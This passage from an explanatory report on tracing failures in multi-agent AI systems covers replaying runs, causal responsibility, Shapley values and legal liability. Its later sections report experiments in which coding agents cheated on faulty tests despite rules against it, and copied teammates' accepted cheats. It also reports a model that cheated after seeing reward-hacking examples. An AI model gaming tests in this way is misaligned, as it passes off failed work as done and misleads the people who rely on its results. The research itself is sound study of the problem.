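| Step 43: send a different email (seven models) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
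| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a different order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: pay a larger refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The edits at steps 34 and 43 both seem to help, although three successes against none could still be chance. The last edit did harm, but without the unedited replays the operator would have seen only five failures and might have concluded that it was merely useless.

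An edit can also repair a run by giving the agents the answer. If the operator changes the bridge team's last message from 67 to 85, the run succeeds, but the operator doesn't learn where it went wrong. To limit this problem, Canale and Soulis allowed only one replacement action and removed or shortened any free text in it.

A re-run may leave the fault in place even when the operator's hints didn't cause its success. In a case from Luan and colleagues, a team had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, but the pages it retrieved didn't contain the data. When the team ran again, it still had no data. It gave the accepted answer, 30%, but acknowledged that it was relying on general weather patterns.

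Whether an edit works also depends on which model finishes the run. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) tested 18 edits to a failed run in a simulated household. Going to the fridge helped a small model most at step 0 but helped a larger one most at step 20, because the larger model succeeded from step 0 without an edit. Across 60 failures, choosing edits by how well they worked for the larger model instead of the small one lowered the small model's success rate by 25 percentage points. Replaying an old failure with a newer model is therefore a poor way to explain it.

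### What a failed edit shows

If an edit doesn't fix a failed run, the diagnosis may be wrong. In one of DoVer's refuted cases, a team of agents was looking for a train's arrival time. The diagnosis was that the browsing agent had not found a data file, so the edit told it to open the file. The agent did so, and the run still failed. It had already opened that file in the original run, so the edit was unlikely to help.

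But the edit may fail for other reasons. In one inconclusive case, DoVer's edit instructed the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article to reach a reference it needed. The agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one page. After Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved PDF handling, DoVer's edits repaired this run and two others that had been inconclusive.

A run may also contain two independent mistakes, each enough to make it fail. If only one is corrected, the run still fails. This might explain some of the 5 failures out of 62 that none of the 13 models could repair with a single action.

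Some edits create a situation that could never have occurred. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn against correcting what an agent has read while leaving the damage in its environment. If an agent has refunded the wrong customer and the operator changes only the message about it, the agent will continue with a history that doesn't match the customer's account. To measure the total effect of the mistake, the operator has to re-run from before the refund or correct the account as well.

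### Testing attribution labels by replay

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, used repeated replays of 47 failed runs by a single coding agent to test the kind of labels that attribution methods are scored against. They restored the run after step t, let the agent continue many times without an edit, and recorded how often it succeeded:

V(t) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from step t

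The drop at step t is V(t − 1) − V(t), where V(t) is the run's chance of success after step t. If that chance falls from 60% to 10% at step 12, most of the loss happened at that step.

Four language models looked for the first mistake in each run. In 26 of their 188 answers they found no mistake, and in only 7 did they name the step where the measured chance of success dropped most. At 66% of the steps they labelled, the chance didn't drop. Some labels came too late, when the chance was already close to zero. A human annotator did little better. The chance didn't drop at 5 of the 10 human-labelled steps that the researchers tested.

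These results don't prove that the labelled steps were harmless. V measures what this agent usually does, not whether correcting a step would have saved the run. An agent that misreads a file nine times out of ten has only about a 10% chance of success before it opens the file. V therefore drops by only about 10 points when the agent misreads it, even though correcting the misreading might save the run. To test a label against the definition of a decisive error, researchers would have to replace the labelled step with a correct one and compare the results with unedited replays. The measurements were also noisy, with as few as 16 replays on each side of a label.

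The study gives another reason to doubt that every failure has one decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success declined over several steps, and no single step accounted for half of the loss. The procedure used an average of 331 replays per run, but in simulated repeats it found the step with the largest drop only 28% of the time. It was better at finding a point after which the agent had almost no chance of success.

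Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used a stricter test on 596 failures by customer-service agents. They looked for an action after which even the correct actions could no longer reach the goal, and found one in only 66 runs. In most of the other runs, the agent stopped while the goal was still within reach. By convention, such a failure is labelled at the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. Always choosing the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time on their data, but did little better than chance on failures whose decisive step replay could confirm.

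### Is the restored state really the same?

Replays are misleading if the restored state differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, and continued from each with a fixed program instead of a language model. When tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the restored runs diverged from the original run, and when they failed 20% of the time, 20 did. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tools would fail. Restoring that position made all 24 runs match.

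Copies restored from the same state matched one another in all 24 cases, so comparing copies wouldn't have revealed the error. The operator has to compare an unedited replay with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no measured check of this kind in the replay methods they reviewed, including DoVer. They don't know how much the error would matter for agents that run on language models, and in their own tests the final results were the same even though the runs differed along the way.

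Liu and Lu (*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, 2026) re-executed the recorded code of 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Only 42 re-runs matched the original in every check, but 68 did when Liu and Lu reset the random number generator before each step. In 25 of the 29 mismatches, the first difference was in printed text that depended on the randomly chosen expiry time of a login token. At least 24 of these runs still ended with the same database changes and test results as the original. In one case, two reconstructions passed every check but behaved differently when continued. After a logout, an earlier login token still worked in one and was rejected in the other. The database records did not show which tokens were still valid.

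### What operators can't rewind

Restoring a program's memory doesn't undo what it did outside the program, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent made a payment or posted on a public website, replaying that step on the live system may repeat the action. The operator can avoid this up to the edit by feeding the agents recorded replies. After the edit, the agents may make requests that have no recorded reply, so the operator needs either a simulated copy of the outside system or the real one. Shah uses simulated tools and leaves real side effects out of scope.

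Other parties also react to what the agents do. If a pricing agent had asked for less, its rival might have answered differently, and a recording contains only the offers the rival actually made. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that re-runs maths and programming tasks with the repair made, but for web browsing it uses a language model to predict the result. That prediction is based on the log, so it has the same weaknesses as other ways of reading the log.

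Many runs can't be restored exactly even in a controlled setting. Shen and colleagues rejected about a quarter of their runs because a command printed something different the second time. DoVer needs a system that can save and load its state at every step, and adding this took Ma and colleagues considerable engineering work.

Testing every step of a 50-step run, with three edits per step and ten replays per edit, would take 1,500 replays, plus the unedited ones. Most operators will have to choose a few suspicious steps to test first. Some evidence suggests that choosing well helps. Luan and colleagues repaired 20.2% of their 536 failures with a single edit at a suspicious-looking step, compared with 3.7% at a random step. But the edits at suspicious steps also came with advice about the problem, so the choice of step may account for only part of the gain.

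### Rewinding by hand

People can also edit and replay runs themselves. AGDebugger, which Ma and colleagues adapted to build DoVer, lets a developer go back to an earlier message, change it and run the agents from there. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, offers checkpoints and a "time travel" function that starts a new branch from an earlier state.

These tools make it easy to try one edit after another until a run succeeds. If unedited replays succeed 30% of the time, a developer who tries five useless edits once each has an 83% chance of seeing at least one success. An edit that seems to work therefore needs fresh replays, because its first success may have been luck.

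### Debugging without replay

Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, propose predicting the results of a replay instead of running one. They replayed many recorded runs with one event, such as a message or a tool call, removed at a time, and measured how much the rest of the run changed. They then trained a small model to predict this effect from 13 features of each event, including its position in the network of messages and how much new information it contained. For a new run, the model ranks the events by predicted effect within milliseconds, without replay.

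On kinds of runs that were not in its training data, the model's five top-ranked events included, on average, 93% of the events with the largest effects. The figure was 73% for a simpler model with the same features. Both results are less impressive given that five events picked at random included 45% in a related test.

The method also avoids most of what makes replays hard to interpret. Its replays were deterministic, the only edit was to remove an event, and most of the runs were adapted from question-answering and similar datasets rather than recorded from working teams. Removing a message can show that later steps depended on it, but not that the message was wrong or that correcting it would have made the run succeed. Cha and colleagues suggest using the predictions to decide where to use a limited number of replays.

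## How is responsibility divided when several agents contributed?

An operator who replays a failed run with one thing changed can miss the cause if two agents contributed. Suppose two agents review payments, and a bank releases the money if either approves. Both approve a fraudulent transfer. If the operator replays the run without agent A's approval, the bank still releases the money because agent B approved it. Removing only B's approval makes no difference either.

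This replay applies the "but for" test from law, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. By this test, neither approval caused the transfer, because removing either one alone would not have prevented it. A search for a single decisive error fails for the same reason.

### Causes that depend on what others did

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a broader definition of an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. An action qualifies if the outcome would have depended on it had certain other things been different. If B had refused, A's approval would have decided whether the money went out, so A's approval is a cause, and B's is too for the same reason. Further conditions keep irrelevant actions from qualifying. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares this definition with the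 NESS test, a legal alternative that looks for a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. A's approval also passes that test, because it was sufficient by itself.

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned the Halpern-Pearl definition into a number:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the action. An action that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote could decide it, so each voter's degree is 1/6. After a 6–5 win, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. In the payment example, A's approval would decide the outcome if B refused, and the same is true of B's if A refused. That is one change in each case, so each agent has a degree of 1/2. If the bank had required both approvals,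 either agent could have stopped the transfer alone, and each would have a degree of 1.

Which agents count as causes depends on how much detail the analyst puts into the causal model. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Both throws are causes if the model includes only who threw, but only Suzy's is if the model also includes whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, if the bank acts on the first approval it receives and ignores any others, only the first approver caused the transfer. An operator can't tell which agent that was if the log doesn't record the approval times.

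Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which also depends on what an agent knew. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, which is the degree of responsibility they should have expected before firing. Likewise, an agent that approved a transfer because of a convincing forged invoice could be fully responsible for the transfer but hardly to blame. To judge blame, the operator needs to know what input the agent had, and perhaps what it should have checked.

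### Shares that add up

Degrees of responsibility needn't add up to 1, so they can't be used directly to divide a bill. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total exactly. Agent i's share is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of agents that doesn't include i, where n is the total number of agents and |S| is the number in S. v(S) is the outcome when the agents in S act as they did and the others follow some baseline behaviour. The second bracket is therefore what agent i adds by joining S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the agents in S come before i. The whole sum is i's average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join.

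The Shapley value divides responsibility into shares that add up to the difference between the full group's outcome and the baseline outcome. An agent that never makes a difference gets zero, and agents that contribute equally get equal shares. The Shapley value is the only method that meets these conditions and also bases each share only on what the agent adds, without lowering the share when the agent adds more.

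In the payment example, let v be 1 if the transfer goes out and 0 if it doesn't, with refusal as the baseline. When either approval is enough, whichever agent joins first makes the difference. When the bank requires both, it is whichever joins second. Each agent comes first in half of the orders, so both cases give the same shares:

| | But-for test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
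| Either approval is enough | Neither is a cause | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Both approvals are needed | Both are causes | 1 each | 1/2 each |

To prevent another fraud, an operator needs to fix only one agent if the bank requires both approvals, but must fix both agents if either approval is enough. The degree of responsibility reflects this difference, unlike the Shapley value. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, describes earlier work that combines the two approaches by using Shapley values to distribute blame in causal models.

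Now add a sensor that falsely reports that some goods have arrived. The bank pays if it has this report and at least one approval. There are six orders in which the three agents could join:

| Order | Agent that completes the transfer |
|---|---|
| Sensor, A, B | A |
| Sensor, B, A | B |
| A, sensor, B | Sensor |
| A, B, sensor | Sensor |
| B, sensor, A | Sensor |
| B, A, sensor | Sensor |

The sensor's share is 2/3, and each approver's is 1/6. The sensor's degree of responsibility is 1, and each approver's is 1/2.

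These shares also depend on how many agents do the same job. With one approver, the sensor and the approver would each get 1/2. With two approvers, the sensor's share rises to 2/3, and with nine it rises to 9/10, even though the sensor behaves the same way each time. If companies split damages this way, the supplier of the approvers could pay less by running more copies.

Shapley values can also divide responsibility among the steps of a run. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong. If an analyst leaves one mistake in place and tests the other, each step seems fully responsible, so the two effects add up to about 2. Shah tested this on a simulated run in which each of the two steps had a 30% chance of going wrong again when redone. The effects of redoing the steps one at a time added up to more than the true total of 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44 and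 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step, and the three values added up to 0.909.

### The same run with the same luck

So far, each agent has acted only once. In a longer run, changing one action also changes what the other agents see and do later, and chance events may turn out differently. A structural causal model represents every state and action as a fixed function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for chance:

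state_t = f( state_{t−1}, actions_{t−1}, noise )

action_{i,t} = g_i( what agent i knows at time t, noise )

To find out what would have happened in a particular run if one action had been different, an analyst infers which noise values could have produced the run, changes the action, and recalculates everything that follows with the same noise. For example, a web server that was down during the run is still down in the recalculated version, whereas it might be working again in an ordinary replay.

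Different functions can fit the same records but imply different answers about what would have happened, as with the two stories about the adviser's hints to the coder. Those stories can be written as causal models in which each hard job has a luck score between 0 and 1 and succeeds with a hint if the score is above 0.5. In one model, a job succeeds without a hint if its score is above 0.7, so hints never spoil a job. In the other, a job succeeds without a hint if its score is below 0.3, so hints sometimes spoil one. Because both models fit the records, the analyst has to assume something about the noise, which here is the luck score.

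### When agents react to each other

In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) use structural causal models to study agents that each see only part of the situation. They argue that both the but-for test and the Halpern-Pearl definition can give strange answers when agents react to what has already happened.

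In one example, an assassin always poisons a victim's water unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at step 1 and leaves it alone at step 2, and the victim dies. Changing only step 1 wouldn't save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the water at step 2. The victim survives only if the analyst changes step 1 and also holds step 2 at "no poison". A but-for test that allows sets of actions therefore counts the assassin's decision not to poison the water at step 2 as part of the cause of death.

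In one example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin sees the bodyguard choose the water, so he poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The latest version of the Halpern-Pearl definition of causation lets an analyst hold other actions fixed as they actually happened. If the poison stays in the wine, moving the antidote to the wine saves the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard couldn't have saved the victim.

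Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition starts from a minimal set of actions that an analyst would have to control to prevent the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause only if its agent would still have had the same information when choosing it. Otherwise it is part of the contingency. Under this definition, the cause is the poisoning at step 1 in the first example and the poisoning of the wine in the second.

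They also found a loophole in the degree of responsibility. An assassin who would have tried only once has a degree of 1, but one who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because preventing the death takes an extra change. An agent could therefore lower its responsibility by planning more attempts. Triantafyllou and colleagues close the loophole by not counting an agent's own actions in the contingency, which gives both assassins a degree of 1.

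To see how much the definitions matter, researchers simulated 250 rounds of a card game in which two agents play as a team against two opponents. They searched the agents' alternative moves for small sets that would have turned a loss or draw into a win. With six cards each, the two agents made 12 moves in total. In at least half of these games, the Halpern-Pearl definition counted as causes two or more moves that should have been contingencies under the researchers' own principle, and the but-for test counted three or more. Correcting this changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a total of 50 to 112% in the most affected games, depending on how the researchers calculated responsibility.

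Even with one definition of cause, the ranking of the agents can depend on how many alternative moves and contingencies the analyst considers. In one study of a five-card game that ended in a draw, considering more of them shifted most of the responsibility from one agent to the other. The study also assumes that the analyst knows every agent's policy and the noise in the run, which operators rarely do.

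### Effects that pass through other agents

An action may matter mainly because of how another agent responds to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies this using a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In each round, an AI recommends a treatment and a clinician accepts or overrides it. Suppose the patient dies after the AI recommended treatment C, but would probably have lived if it had recommended E. This may be because E is the better treatment, or because the clinician would have overridden E and chosen something else.

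To measure how much of the effect passes through the clinician, the researchers compare three scenarios:

- **Alternative:** the AI recommends E. The analyst notes everything the clinician would do from then on.
- **Actual:** the AI recommends C, and the run goes as it did.
- **Mixed:** the AI does what it did in the actual run, while the clinician does what it would have done in the alternative.

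The clinician-specific effect is the patient's chance of survival in the mixed scenario minus the result of the actual run.

The simulated patients had four vital signs, and some had diabetes. The AI chose among eight combinations of antibiotics, ventilation and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The researchers trained it on slightly wrong information about how well the drugs work, to give the clinician reasons to override it. A run succeeded if the patient survived 20 rounds or went home earlier. The researchers took 100 failed runs at each level of the clinician's trust in the AI and selected 9,197 alternative actions that would each have given at least an 80% chance of success.

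At a trust level of 0.6 out of 1, close to 40% of the selected AI actions had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. An analyst who looked only at the total effect would have credited the AI's choice of treatment for these improvements, although the clinician's response alone could have produced most of the benefit. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose and reached zero when the clinician accepted everything. The path-specific effect, an older measure, was still positive at that point, even though the clinician never intervened.

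These calculations assume noise monotonicity: in any circumstances, a higher noise value never leads to a lower-ranked result. In the coder example, this assumption leaves only the model in which hints never spoil a job. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a noise-monotonic model can reproduce the probabilities of any system they consider, so records of a system's behaviour can't refute the assumption.

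The assumption also requires the analyst to rank the possible states and actions. In a second simulation, where the researchers knew the true causal model, wrong rankings could cause large errors. Small errors in estimating the agents' policies had less effect. The sepsis simulation had no known causal model, but its results changed with trust in similar ways under five other randomly chosen rankings. These trends are therefore more reliable than the figure for any single action.

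### Splitting up the effect of one action

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, go on to divide the whole effect of an action. In one failed sepsis run, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of ventilation at step 10. Giving vasopressors instead would have succeeded with a probability of 82%. If the patient had received the original treatment, but both agents had acted afterwards as they would have after the new one, the probability would have been 37.4%. The researchers write the split as:

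total effect = effect through agents − reverse state effect

0.82 = 0.374 − (−0.446)

The reverse state effect is the change in the chance of success from undoing the new treatment's influence on the patient while keeping the agents' new behaviour. Here the chance falls by 44.6 percentage points, so that much of the benefit comes through the patient's condition.

Shapley values then divide the agents' part. Here v(S) is the effect that passes through the agents in S while the others act as they did in the actual run. The approximate result is:

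| Route from the clinician's action to the outcome | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| The patient's condition | 54.4% |
| The AI's later recommendations | 26.5% |
| The clinician's own later decisions | 19.1% |

Assigning blame from such a table requires judging what the clinician could foresee. If the clinician could have predicted everything except the AI's responses, Triantafyllou and colleagues would assign it 73.5% of the blame for the action.

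They also tested the method on 8,728 alternative actions from 600 failed runs. Adding the AI-specific and clinician-specific effects missed the agents' total effect by up to 95%. The Shapley shares add up to the total effect by definition, so the fact that they did in this test isn't evidence that each share is right.

The split between the agents and the patient's condition depends on which the analyst changes first, much as the two terms of the Price equation depend on the choice of weights. Starting with the patient's condition instead of the agents' behaviour would generally give different shares.

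The method can also give an orchestrator no credit for its instructions. In another simulation, a language model directed two agents that delivered objects. When the researchers made one agent pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model told it to deliver to a different place. The method attributed all of the effect through agents to the delivery agent and none to the language model, because only the delivery agent acted directly on the environment. To find out whether the new instruction mattered, an operator would have to change the instruction itself.

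### Compared with what?

An agent's Shapley value depends on the baseline that replaces it. In *MACIE*, Weinberg (2025) calculated Shapley values for ten agents in four small simulated tasks, using random moves as the baseline. Seven had negative scores, meaning the team would have done better, on average, if any one of them had moved at random. The agents followed simple greedy rules and had not been trained extensively.

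A different baseline could reverse such a result. Suppose a delivery agent earns its team 6 points, random moves would have earned 8, and standing still would have earned nothing. The agent's contribution is −2 compared with moving at random and +6 compared with standing still. A report that the agent harmed the team is therefore incomplete unless it names the baseline.

The figure of seven in ten is uncertain because Weinberg's text and table of scores disagree. The table has negative scores for all three agents in a navigation task, but the text describes the same numbers as improvements over random moves. The table also has three negative scores for a traffic task, but the text describes all the scores in that task as positive. If the text is right in both cases, only one agent in ten had a negative score.

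Choosing a baseline is harder for language-model teams because the effect of removing an agent depends on how the rest of the system works. If an operator removes an agent that approves payments, a payment might wait, fail or go through unchecked. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes Shapley values as training rewards for such teams and treats a negative value as a sign that an agent lowers performance. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that keeping or removing a set of agents doesn't fully define what to measure, because an agent's contribution depends on the workflow.

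### The cost of larger groups

An exact Shapley calculation needs the outcome for every possible set of agents. There are 8 sets for three agents, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. If the agents behave randomly, each set needs several runs. At ten runs per set, a team of ten agents would need 10,240 runs.

Analysts can reduce the computation by sampling. Shah averages over randomly chosen orders instead of all of them. Triantafyllou and colleagues point to a method whose number of evaluations grows roughly as n (log n)², provided the outcome has fixed limits. Each evaluation can still be slow. In their delivery simulation, the language model took more than 90% of the time needed to generate one alternative run.

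There is little evidence on how well these estimates work for large teams. MACIE took 3.18 seconds for all four tasks, but no task had more than three agents. It sampled 12 to 15 sets of agents per task, where only 4 or 8 exist, so its speed is almost no evidence of how fast it would be with larger groups. Weinberg suggests that teams of ten or more may require grouping agents together. Grouping would also change the shares of responsibility, as replacing two approvers with one does.

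Chockler and Halpern prove that calculating degrees of responsibility exactly belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is fast in every case.

### Dividing legal liability

Courts may need to divide responsibility when agents from several companies cause harm together. Anita Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes a scenario in which company X's agent hands a task to company Y's agent, which calls on company Z's. If their interaction causes harm, a court needs to know what each developer's agent contributed to apportion fault.

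Existing rules offer limited help in dividing liability. A California law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026 and prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't specify how several companies should share liability. Product-liability rules for components assume that a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, whereas an orchestrator may choose another company's agent during the run. The company that deployed the orchestrator may not know which agents the orchestrator used.

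According to Srinivasan, most multi-agent systems don't record the instructions and data that pass between agents at each handoff. She proposes requiring companies to log which agent acted, who built it, what it received and what it produced, with a verifiable identity for each agent.

Such logs would show who took part and what each agent knew, which is essential for judging blame. They wouldn't be enough to calculate Shapley values, because they record only what the full group did. An expert would also have to estimate what smaller groups would have done, and might need access to the same versions of three companies' agents.

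Srinivasan also wants legislators to choose a rule for dividing liability. Proportional fault would require working out each company's share. Under joint and several liability, the victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies, which could argue about their shares afterwards. A third option is to presume that the orchestrator's developer is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise, which would give that developer a strong reason to keep the records that are now missing.

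## How can a group's behaviour be traced to one rule or message?

Dividing responsibility among agents doesn't help when the cause is something they all share, such as a line in every agent's instructions. An experimenter can measure the line's effect by running many copies of the group, including the line in some copies chosen at random, and comparing the results. The random choice should roughly even out other differences between the two sets of copies.

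When agents interact, the experimenter should compare groups rather than individual agents. If the members of each team always end up copying one another, ten teams of 16 agents provide ten independent results rather than 160. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of interaction. Some groups interact for 30 rounds, while others with the same briefing don't interact. Because interaction also gives agents more chances to think, another set of agents gets several private model calls per round but no contact with anyone.

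### Where the first cheats came from

Vaid ran 17 experiments on cheating by coding agents, with 20,111 agents in total (an agent that worked for several rounds is counted once per round). Before each experiment, Vaid wrote down the design, the main measure and the analysis, which left little room to pick favourable results afterwards. In most of the experiments, Vaid also prepared the teammates' work in advance, so the agents under test couldn't affect one another and each counts as a separate result.

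Each problem had a faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade cheating on the test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Of the 60 agents working alone, 4 (7%) cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated in the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was still empty, so they can't have copied anyone.

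Working in a team might seem to be the cause, but the team instructions also contained an extra sentence, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Vaid therefore gave the sentence to lone agents and removed it for agents in teams:

| | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 4 of 60 (7%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| In a team, with an empty record | 4 of 68 (6%) | 133 of 408 (33%) |

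The sentence raised cheating by 37 percentage points among lone agents and by 27 among agents in teams. Being in a team didn't raise cheating, with or without the sentence. The four figures come from three experiments with slightly different sets of problems, so the smaller gaps mean little, but the effect of the sentence is too large to be explained by the different problems.

### What seeing a cheat adds

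In later rounds, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because agents weren't randomly assigned to see one. If some problems were especially tempting to cheat on, teams working on them would have had more cheats in the record and more agents likely to cheat regardless of what they saw.

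Vaid avoided this by planting records with a chosen number of accepted cheats:

| Model | No cheats in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing a single cheat raised cheating by 41 to 77 points, and by 52 points for gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in the live teams. The 90-point gap in those teams therefore probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat.

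Planted material can also hide an effect. Agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters. Someone who had tested only the experimenters' cheats might have concluded that cheating hardly spreads.

The effect could carry over to a new task. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem whose record was empty, compared with 32% of those whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the carry-over seems to depend on having the earlier conversation in context.

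Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

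Every network had a planted cheater, so it's unclear from the networks alone how much cheating would have arisen without one. In a separate experiment, only 2 of 159 agents in teams of 256 cheated when the record was empty, which suggests that group size wasn't responsible. But showing agents six honest teammates whose code had failed raised cheating from 0% to 14%, so some of the cheating in the networks may have started that way. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in networks where neighbours shared neighbours. Although the networks contained thousands of agents, there were only 12 networks to compare, so that difference could easily be chance.

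Group size can affect other behaviours. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) found that it changed the outcome of a simple coordination game, and that the effect was non-linear and differed between models. Results from teams of four may therefore be a poor guide to how teams of forty behave.

### Permission or method?

Vaid's two explanations for the copying are that the label "accepted" acts as permission and that the cheat supplies a working method. Results for gpt-5.6-luna from four of the experiments cover all the combinations:

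| What the agents had | Permission | Method | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | No | No | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| The sentence about acceptance | Yes | No | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A teammate's cheat, with no label or sentence | No | Yes | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| An accepted cheat and the sentence | Yes | Yes | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The sentence increased cheating even when agents had nothing to copy, which supports the permission explanation. The method explanation also has support, because cheating increased after a cheat that nobody had approved. Both probably contribute, but the third row doesn't test method alone, because a teammate's cheating can also suggest that the group tolerates it.

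To remove that suggestion, Vaid showed lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from. Cheating rose only from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. But describing the cheat as a teammate's accepted work made no difference in that experiment, so the cheat may have been unconvincing.

Changing only the label on a recorded cheat gives better evidence about whether agents copy it because it seems permitted. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was marked as accepted than when it was marked as rejected, had no label, or had its acceptance reversed. But an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. This fits the explanation that agents also learn from the record how to cheat.

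Vaid also trained a probe on the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, to look for signs of permission to cheat. On a scale where 0 means working alone and 1 means being told that cheating is allowed, agents scored 0.49 after seeing a cheat labelled as accepted and 0.35 after seeing it without the label. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weak evidence that the label mattered.

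Permission and method may not fully explain the copying, because some agents may also have taken the acceptance as a sign that the test was right. When Vaid added a note to the record saying that the test was known to be wrong, copying by gpt-4.1 fell from 86% to 44%, although the record still contained the accepted label and the cheat. The same note lowered copying by gpt-5.6-luna only from 95% to 81%.

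### How far do the results extend?

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. With an accepted cheat in view, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, so it could clearly see the problem. But Anthropic's models don't always resist copying better than OpenAI's. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) showed coding agents ten submissions by an agent that had learned to cheat during training. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its own submissions and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. When the examples came from an agent that cheated in a different way, Claude Opus 4.7's rate was 19%.

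Vaid's experiments have other limits. Fourteen of the 17 used one model, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts in working teams.

### When two rules act together

So far each experiment has changed one thing at a time, which can mislead if rules depend on each other. Suppose rule A tells coding agents to finish quickly, and rule B lets them decide which tests to run. An experimenter measures how often teams skip an important test:

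| | Without rule B | With rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Without rule A | 4% | 8% |
| With rule A | 6% | 60% |

Adding rule A to a team with neither rule raises the rate by 2 points, while removing it from a team with both lowers the rate by 52 points. Both figures are correct, but they measure A's effect in different teams, so an operator has to say which teams the question is about.

*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) defines the interaction between factors as the actual result minus the result expected from adding up their separate effects. Here that is

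60 − (4 + 2 + 4) = 50 points

Together the rules raise the rate by 56 points, and 50 of those appear only when both are present. Removing either rule prevents all 50, so the share due to A has no single value. Counting everything each removal prevents would give A 52 points and B 54, which add up to 106 instead of 56. Shapley values would split the joint effect equally, giving A 27 points and B 29, which do add up to 56, but other splits would fit the data equally well.

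Dates can mislead in the same way. If the operator introduced A in March and B in April, nearly all of the rise would come in April, and B would look responsible. If the operator introduced B first, A would look responsible.

An experimenter has to test combinations of rules to find such effects. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tests every combination of five components of an agent's design, which takes 2⁵ = 32 versions. Each extra rule doubles the number of versions, so in practice operators have to choose which combinations to test.

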